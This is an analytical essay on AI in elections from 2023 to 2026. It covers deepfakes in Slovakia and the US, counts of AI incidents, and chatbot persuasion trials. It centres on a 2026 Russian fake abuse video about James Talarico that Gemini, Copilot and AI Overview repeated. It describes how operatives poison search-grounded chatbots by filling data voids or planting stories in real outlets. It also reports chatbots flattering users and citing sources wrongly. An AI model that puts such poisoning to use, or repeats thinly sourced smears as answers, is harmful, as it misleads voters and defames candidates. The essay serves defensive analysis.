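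Kamarck's own main example shows the limits of real-name registration. In the summer of 2024, a rumour that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets spread from local Facebook groups to neo-Nazis, then to X accounts with millions of followers. J. D. Vance and Trump, the two most powerful people to spread it, did so under their own names, Trump in a presidential debate. Springfield received thirty-three bomb threats. The rumour didn't need a deepfake to spread, and one popular post used a photograph of a man holding a bird.

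### Three foreign campaigns

China-linked groups tried using AI early in the year. In *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, traced two networks that attacked Taiwan's governing party before the vote of 13 January. The first network promoted a 318-page "secret history" accusing the outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. Its YouTube channels posted at least 490 videos about the book in a week, some with AI-generated presenters, before YouTube suspended the channels. The second network spread supposedly leaked government documents and a fake DNA test purporting to show that the presidential candidate Lai Ching-te had an illegitimate child. Inauthentic accounts mentioned the alleged child more than 13,000 times on the eve of the election.

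The first campaign used AI-generated presenters, but ASPI does not attribute the forged DNA test to AI. Both campaigns depended on fake accounts to spread their stories. Lai won, but his party lost its majority in parliament. ASPI thought discontent with the party's domestic policies and the cost of living was a more likely cause than Chinese propaganda, and judged the overall effect of the operations minimal.

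In October a video spread on X in which a man accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, of sexual abuse. The man gave the name of one of Walz's former students, but the real former student told *The Washington Post* that he was not the man in the video. Researchers attributed it to Storm-1516, their name for a Russia-linked group known for staged and AI-made whistleblower videos, and American intelligence officials also blamed Russia. The Treasury's sanctions notice that December mentioned a manipulated video but not how it was manipulated. AI may have generated the face, but Storm-1516 had made similar videos with hired actors, and this one was persuasive because it used a real person's name and a connection to Walz that voters could look up.

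Iran did more damage through conventional hacking than with AI. James Lindsay, a CFR senior fellow outside the program, mentions its successful hack of the Trump campaign in CFR's *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026). According to Microsoft's August 2024 account, hackers took over a former adviser's email account and used it to send a campaign official a malicious link. They then offered stolen documents to journalists, most of whom declined to publish them. Nothing in the public account of the hack required AI. A separate Iranian operation did use ChatGPT to write articles and posts about the election. OpenAI closed the accounts that August and found that hardly anyone had read the articles or posts.

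American intelligence agencies concluded in September 2024 that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. The three cases are consistent with that judgement. They also support Duffy's forecast about cost and speed, but suggest that neither had been much of an obstacle for foreign propagandists.

### The Slovak recording

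Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a fake, AI-made recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal, pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Lindsay adds in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Election 2024* (2024) that he also seemed to plan to raise taxes on beer. The recording appeared as the pre-election silence began, when the law restricts what media and politicians may say, so a rebuttal was hard to spread. Robert Fico's Smer party, which was friendlier to Russia, won with about 23 per cent of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.

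Nobody knows how many people heard the recording, how many believed it or how they would otherwise have voted, although the sequence of events has made it famous as the deepfake that swung an election. To change which party came first, it would have had to move about one in forty voters directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or drive about one in twenty voters away from Progressive Slovakia. Smer was already ahead in earlier polls. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, whom Simon and Altay quote, call the popular account "reductive" because it leaves out the public demand for Fico's message in a country with deep divisions and considerable sympathy for Russia.

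These objections do not prove that the recording had no effect. It may have lost Progressive Slovakia some votes without changing which party came first. But there is no evidence that could distinguish a small effect from none, and it is too late to collect any.

The same problem affects every real operation. Lindsay writes that too many things influence voters' behaviour to isolate the effect of any one campaign, which is why American government investigations have described foreign operations' methods and extent instead. Comparing people who saw a fake with people who didn't fails to isolate its effect, because those who see a smear of a candidate often already dislike the candidate. A researcher can remove that difference by choosing at random who sees a message, but a foreign intelligence service has no reason to distribute its messages that way.

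Such trials of ordinary campaigning have found tiny effects. A review of forty field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Another eight-month trial, with about two million voters, produced only small changes in turnout. Simon and Altay infer that deepfakes are unlikely to do much better. This is reasonable, but an accusation of vote-rigging two days before polling differs from an ordinary advertisement, and voters in multiparty systems may switch parties more easily than Americans do.

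### Counting the cases

Several groups have tried to measure AI use in the 2024 elections. The largest count comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland. It collected media reports from all fifty countries that held competitive national elections and had a panel of scientists vet them. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents in four-fifths of those countries. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of them and foreign actors a fifth, while almost half had no known source. The reports described AI's role as harmful in 69 per cent of cases.

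That percentage depends partly on what journalists consider news. IPIE itself warns that the effect on particular elections remains difficult to measure. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, mistakenly describes all 215 incidents as deepfakes or disinformation in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, though it also reports that 38 per cent of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial.

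Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, studied a smaller collection compiled by the magazine *WIRED*. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024) sorts 78 cases by intent and finds no attempt to deceive in 39. For instance, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They also classed wrong answers from chatbots as non-deceptive, so the 39 cases were not necessarily harmless.

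Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the same deception would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI, using a photo editor or voice actor, in each of the other 39 cases. One of the best-known was a robocall in January 2024 that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. A human impersonator could have recorded it. Biden won the primary with three times as many votes as the runner-up, although his name wasn't on the ballot.

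The best evidence against the forecast that cheap production would transform disinformation is how little AI-generated content researchers found. The News Literacy Project, an American educational group, found AI in about 6 per cent of the false election claims it recorded. In India, a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that disinformation is limited by the number of people willing to believe a false story, and that those people will accept a crude one.

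All these counts are probably too low. *WIRED* counted 78 cases and IPIE 215, so at least one list missed many. Parties have little reason to admit to using AI, as the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) notes in its *AI Democracy Initiative*, and a fake good enough to fool everyone would not appear on any list. The WhatsApp study is less likely to have missed unreported cases because it started from messages rather than news reports. Still, an extremely large number of cases would have to be undetected for the true share to be far above 1 per cent.

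Restraint may also explain some of the low numbers. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of the people who make this material, reports that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone instead of attacking an opponent, to limit legal and reputational risks. If so, the numbers could rise when those risks fall, even if the technology does not improve. Foreign agents working under false names have no reputation to protect.

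Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on the 2024 elections but not subtle ones. They had doubted the alarm before the elections and were largely right. They also argue that a mass swing caused by AI would have shown up in the polls. This is true of a large swing, but it is less reassuring in a contest as close as the American one, where, as Kamarck observed, a couple of thousand votes can decide a state, too few for any poll to detect.

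### Doubt about genuine recordings

Duffy and Brandt most feared that voters would dismiss true recordings as fake, a harm that a count of fakes doesn't measure. In August 2024 Trump made one of the year's most prominent false claims about AI when he said that Kamala Harris had used it to invent the crowd in a photograph of her arrival at a Michigan airport. Thousands of people had been there. According to the Atlantic Council (2024), people who believed the claim pointed out that the side of Harris's plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane was at the wrong angle to do so.

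The extent of such doubt is uncertain. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay cite, people who had seen deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them which items were fake. Simon and Altay found no good evidence of a similar loss of trust outside the laboratory, and they expect people to rely more on sources they already trust. That would protect established newspapers more than an unknown witness with genuine phone footage.

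### What AI can do to voters' opinions

How people used AI in 2024 is a poor guide to how persuasive it can be. Hause Lin and colleagues tested its persuasiveness in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). About two months before the American election, they randomly assigned more than 2,300 people to a text conversation with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump, and measured their preferences on a 100-point scale before and after.

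The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had measured for television-style advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with some 3,600 participants, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. The chatbots persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers prevented this. Some of their claims were inaccurate, more often when they were arguing for a right-wing candidate.

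A point on this scale is a small change in warmth or inclination, not a percentage of votes. The participants had also agreed to take part and stayed for the whole conversation, whereas a real campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues, whom Simon and Altay quote, found that this difficulty still made traditional campaigning easier to scale up. The experiment is therefore compatible with how little effect AI content appeared to have in 2024, when most of the AI content that worried people was clips and pictures that a voter might glance at for a few seconds.

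Reaching people costs much less when they come to the chatbot on their own. In the surveys that Simon and Altay cite, the share of people using generative AI for news rose from 5 per cent in 2024 to 7 per cent in 2025. An ordinary chatbot is not instructed to promote a candidate, so the results from *Nature* do not directly apply to it. However, it can still repeat a false story to someone who asks in good faith whether it is true.

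## The 2026 Talarico video and the chatbots that repeated it

Two weeks before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, chatbots repeated such a story about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Texas. Jessica Brandt analysed the case on the eve of the vote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

Brandt is CFR's senior fellow for technology and national security. According to her CFR biography, during the 2024 election she ran the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which led the American intelligence agencies' work against foreign influence. As of June 2026, the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program's page did not list her among its experts, so her article belongs to CFR's wider work on technology.

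### The video

According to Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, the operation began in September, when somebody opened an X account under a real man's name and photograph. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, the account posted a video of a young man who said that Talarico had taught him English in San Antonio and had assaulted him in 2012. Fifteen bots shared it at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. According to Brandt, more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

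The accusation was false. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported on 21 October that the man whose identity the forgers had stolen said he was not the person in the video. Shalev adds that the San Antonio police had no report of an assault. Within a day, Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, attributed the video with high confidence to Storm-1516, which had made almost the same accusation against Tim Walz in 2024. Other researchers also linked the video to the group.

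Brandt calls the video "likely" AI-generated, but this uncertainty hardly affects the argument, since an actor could have read the same script. Talarico was not the only target. 95.5 WSB's *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes videos that misused real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates.

Americans had already attacked Talarico with AI-generated advertisements, though voters could at least find out who was behind them. According to *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026), a conservative nonprofit group released several in June that distorted his words and positions.

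### From a post to an answer

Almost twenty-four hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, did the same. Brandt bases her argument on this finding, which comes from NewsGuard.

Brandt considers the mechanism simple. Russian operatives put the story online, several language models absorbed it, and some of them repeated it to users. The models almost certainly picked it up through web search rather than training. A model is trained on text collected before its release, so it could hardly have learned about a video from the previous day that way. Chatbots typically answer questions about the news by searching the web and summarising the results. This makes the accusation easier to correct than a falsehood in the training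 data, because better search results can change the answer without any change to the model.

On the first morning there were few better results to find. A data void can form around a single question about a famous person. Talarico and his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, were fighting one of the most expensive Senate races in the country, and the web held plenty of material about him. It held almost nothing reliable on whether he had abused a pupil, because journalists don't usually refute an allegation before anyone has made it. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting such gaps. Yoel Roth had described the danger on CFR's podcast three years earlier.

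The last step concerns Brandt most. The chatbots gave the story "the authority of an answer rather than a post". On X, a sceptical reader could look at the account's short history and read the replies. A chatbot's answer omits both and presents the accusation in the same tone as an answer about polling hours. AI Overview also cited pages that did not mention the matter, which gave readers who saw the citations but did not open them a reason to trust the claim.

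Somebody had accused Talarico, so a bare "yes" to NewsGuard's question would have been literally true but grossly misleading about him. A good answer would have said that a single account had posted the claim the day before and that no one had confirmed it.

### Borrowed credibility

Brandt places the episode in a longer history of Russia using channels that others built and audiences already trust. In 2016 it used an invented journalist to place articles on real alternative news sites. In 2020 it recruited freelance journalists, some of them American, who did not know whom they were working for. In 2024 it secretly paid prominent right-leaning influencers.

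The comparison is a good one, but Brandt points out that Russia had to deceive or pay people in all three earlier cases, whereas Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots only incidentally. A group that wanted 850,000 views on X would have done the same things without chatbots. Brandt offers search engines as a closer precedent. In the previous decade, they returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects with little authoritative material, though no one at the search companies intended it.

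Storm-1516 has had plenty of chances to notice the benefit, though. In July 2024 NewsGuard found that ten leading AI models repeated narratives linked to the group 31.75 per cent of the time, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The models treated sites the operation had set up, such as the "Boston Times", as real local newspapers. In September 2025 NewsGuard reported that a Storm-1516 campaign against Moldova's elections had drawn 17 million views on X and had also reached AI models. Anyone running such an operation can read these reports, so even if the effect was accidental in Texas, it may be deliberate in future.

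Iranian operatives sought the same kind of credibility by an older method, getting false stories into real news outlets. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped their effort to place almost 100 of these stories, under the bylines of seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. They had used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the copy. Ahmed quotes Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, who said the writing seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. This was a clear advance on the Iranian operation of 2024, whose articles hardly anyone read.

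The two routes could also be combined. A chatbot that discounts day-old posts on X may still rely on an article in a real regional newspaper, and a false story placed there in advance would fill the data void before anyone asked. There is no evidence that the Iranian articles reached chatbots this way, but this method would be more dangerous than the one used against Talarico because it would supply the reputable source his accusers lacked.

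### How often chatbots repeat falsehoods

Three products from two companies failed NewsGuard's test, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tools NewsGuard tested and how many times it asked each one the question. Gemini and AI Overview both come from Google and may have drawn on the same search results, in which case their failures are not really separate. Brandt's remark that "some" of the models repeated the claim implies that others did not. She says the problem occurred at least in the hours after the video surfaced, but she doesn't say how long it lasted.

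Other tests from 2026 gave more encouraging results. The Brennan Center tested six chatbots with false claims taken from the profiles and social media feeds of election deniers. All six disputed every conspiracy theory, even under repeated questioning. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that this surprised him, because chatbots tend to flatter users and adopt their opinions. The chatbots often praised the questioner's patriotism or sympathised with their suspicions before giving the facts. Norden says this approach persuades suspicious people better than contempt does, so the flattery may have helped.

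The details were less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had a factual error. In one of Ahmed's examples, Anthropic's Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A suspicious reader who caught that mistake might well reject the rest of the answer.

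The Brennan Center's claims were about rigged machines, mail ballots and fraudulent voters. Years of court cases, audits and fact-checks support the rebuttals, and many of them are in a model's training data. A model can also reason from how elections work, as Claude did. Neither helps with a new accusation against one man, because general knowledge can't establish what happened in a San Antonio classroom in 2012. Norden was reassured that election conspiracy theories rarely change, and he predicted that the same ones would return in 2026. His interviewer, Justin Hendrix, pointed out that false claims about particular candidates were different. The Talarico video made such a claim, but it resembled the earlier Walz video. Both featured a former student with a similar story and were posted on X in the last weeks of a campaign, so a system with information about the Walz video had good reason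 to suspect the new one.

Chatbots can also reject fairly new falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, using false stories about current events. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all the chatbots, and AI Overview, replied that the premise was wrong. In a version of the same report, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) concludes that chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods and spread them less than search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse, which is consistent with AI Overview's failure in October.

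The monastery story had been public long enough for NewsGuard to prepare a fact-check, whereas the Talarico video was a day old. This supports Brandt's view that the first hours are the most dangerous. But when Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims in circulation, it got misinformation both before and after publishing its own articles on them. Some failures therefore come from how a tool searches or weighs its sources, and would continue even if journalists could fact-check every false claim immediately.

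### Reach and result

Brandt argues that a chatbot's answer helps propaganda reach a much broader audience than any social media post could. The potential audience is large. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to a Pew survey of June 2026 cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). But the relevant audience here is the people who asked about Talarico and abuse while the answers were wrong, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there were.

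Most of those people had probably heard the accusation already, since they asked about it. The chatbot would have confirmed the story for them rather than introduced it. That is still a serious failure, perhaps a worse one than spreading a rumour to people who had not heard it, because it misleads people who try to check. But it supports Brandt's point about credibility much better than her point about reach.

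Talarico beat Paxton, according to the projection in CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). He became the first Democrat Texans had elected to the Senate since 1988, as Cobler (2026) noted in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*. He may still have lost votes because of the video.

Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions remained about the technology's reliability and effectiveness. Their article drew on a meeting of researchers held days before the election, so it reflects little evidence from the vote itself.

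### What the companies promised

In September, Google and Microsoft both announced safeguards for the midterms. Microsoft acknowledged then that election information changes quickly and can be incomplete or contested, which fairly describes what went wrong five weeks later. Neither company answered NewsGuard's request for comment.

OpenAI's measures show what such safeguards usually cover. On 20 October, the day the video appeared, the company announced that ChatGPT now offered American voters information on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials (OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026)). This is useful because the answers differ between states and often between counties. It works because an official answer exists and somebody keeps it up to date, whereas no office keeps an official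 record of which rumours about candidates are false.

Brandt therefore wants chatbots, especially close to an election, to warn users when information is limited or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. The proposal's strong practical advantage is that nobody has to prove within hours that a video is fake, and the chatbot doesn't have to recognise AI-generated material, which chatbots do badly. In the Brennan Center's tests, they sometimes credited AI-made images to real photographers. A tool would only need to detect that all the support for a claim was a day old and came from one account. Catching AI Overview's mistake required an even simpler check of whether the cited pages mentioned the claim.

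The drawback is that true stories can also begin with a single source. A real victim who comes forward two weeks before an election would set off the same warning, and the candidate could cite it as a reason to doubt the victim, a small example of the liar's dividend. The warning would have to describe the evidence without suggesting that the claim is false. An answer such as "one account posted this yesterday and no news organisation has confirmed it" would be accurate whether the story is true or false, which makes Brandt's recommendation one of the few in this field that could work when it is needed. It would be less effective against a story planted in a real newspaper.

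### The government's retreat

The US government has meanwhile withdrawn from much of this work. James Lindsay wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026 that the second Trump administration had rolled back many of the steps that the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations had all taken to limit foreign influence and protect election systems. Russia, China and Iran were still running influence operations. China's were smaller and usually targeted candidates for lesser offices who had criticised its government.

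Official announcements from 2025 support Lindsay's claim. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, which he accused of censoring Americans. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt had run, and move its main functions elsewhere.

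According to Norden, local officials have also lost training and free services that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once gave them, and the federal government has stopped supporting the network through which they shared information about threats. Many would now refuse the help if it returned, because they no longer trust Washington and the people they used to work with have left. States have replaced some of this help. Almost every vote in the country now leaves a paper record (Louisiana is the main exception), but paper records protect only the count.

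The old arrangements probably would not have helped Talarico. In 2024 intelligence officials took several days to blame Russia publicly for the Walz video. Graphika took one day in 2026, and the chatbots were already giving wrong answers by then. *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026) reports that US intelligence confirmed a broader Russian campaign that same week. If that is right, the agencies have not gone entirely silent. Still, an official statement carries weight that a private company's report may not, and it gives chatbots a solid source to cite for the rest of a campaign.

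The retreat may have done more damage to the sources chatbots can cite. Many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's tests led to Justice Department and CISA pages, and Norden says the administration had taken down a lot of them. When a government deletes accurate pages about elections, it creates data voids on subjects that had none. Norden was more worried that agencies chatbots treat as reliable might begin to publish falsehoods. The risk is plausible. In July 2026 Trump warned in a televised address that American elections were vulnerable to foreign attack and accused China of seeking to influence the 2020 vote, but Lindsay points out that the actions he cited involved the legal acquisition of voter rolls. Norden did not know how a chatbot should treat an official source that publishes falsehoods, but thought AI companies should be planning for it.
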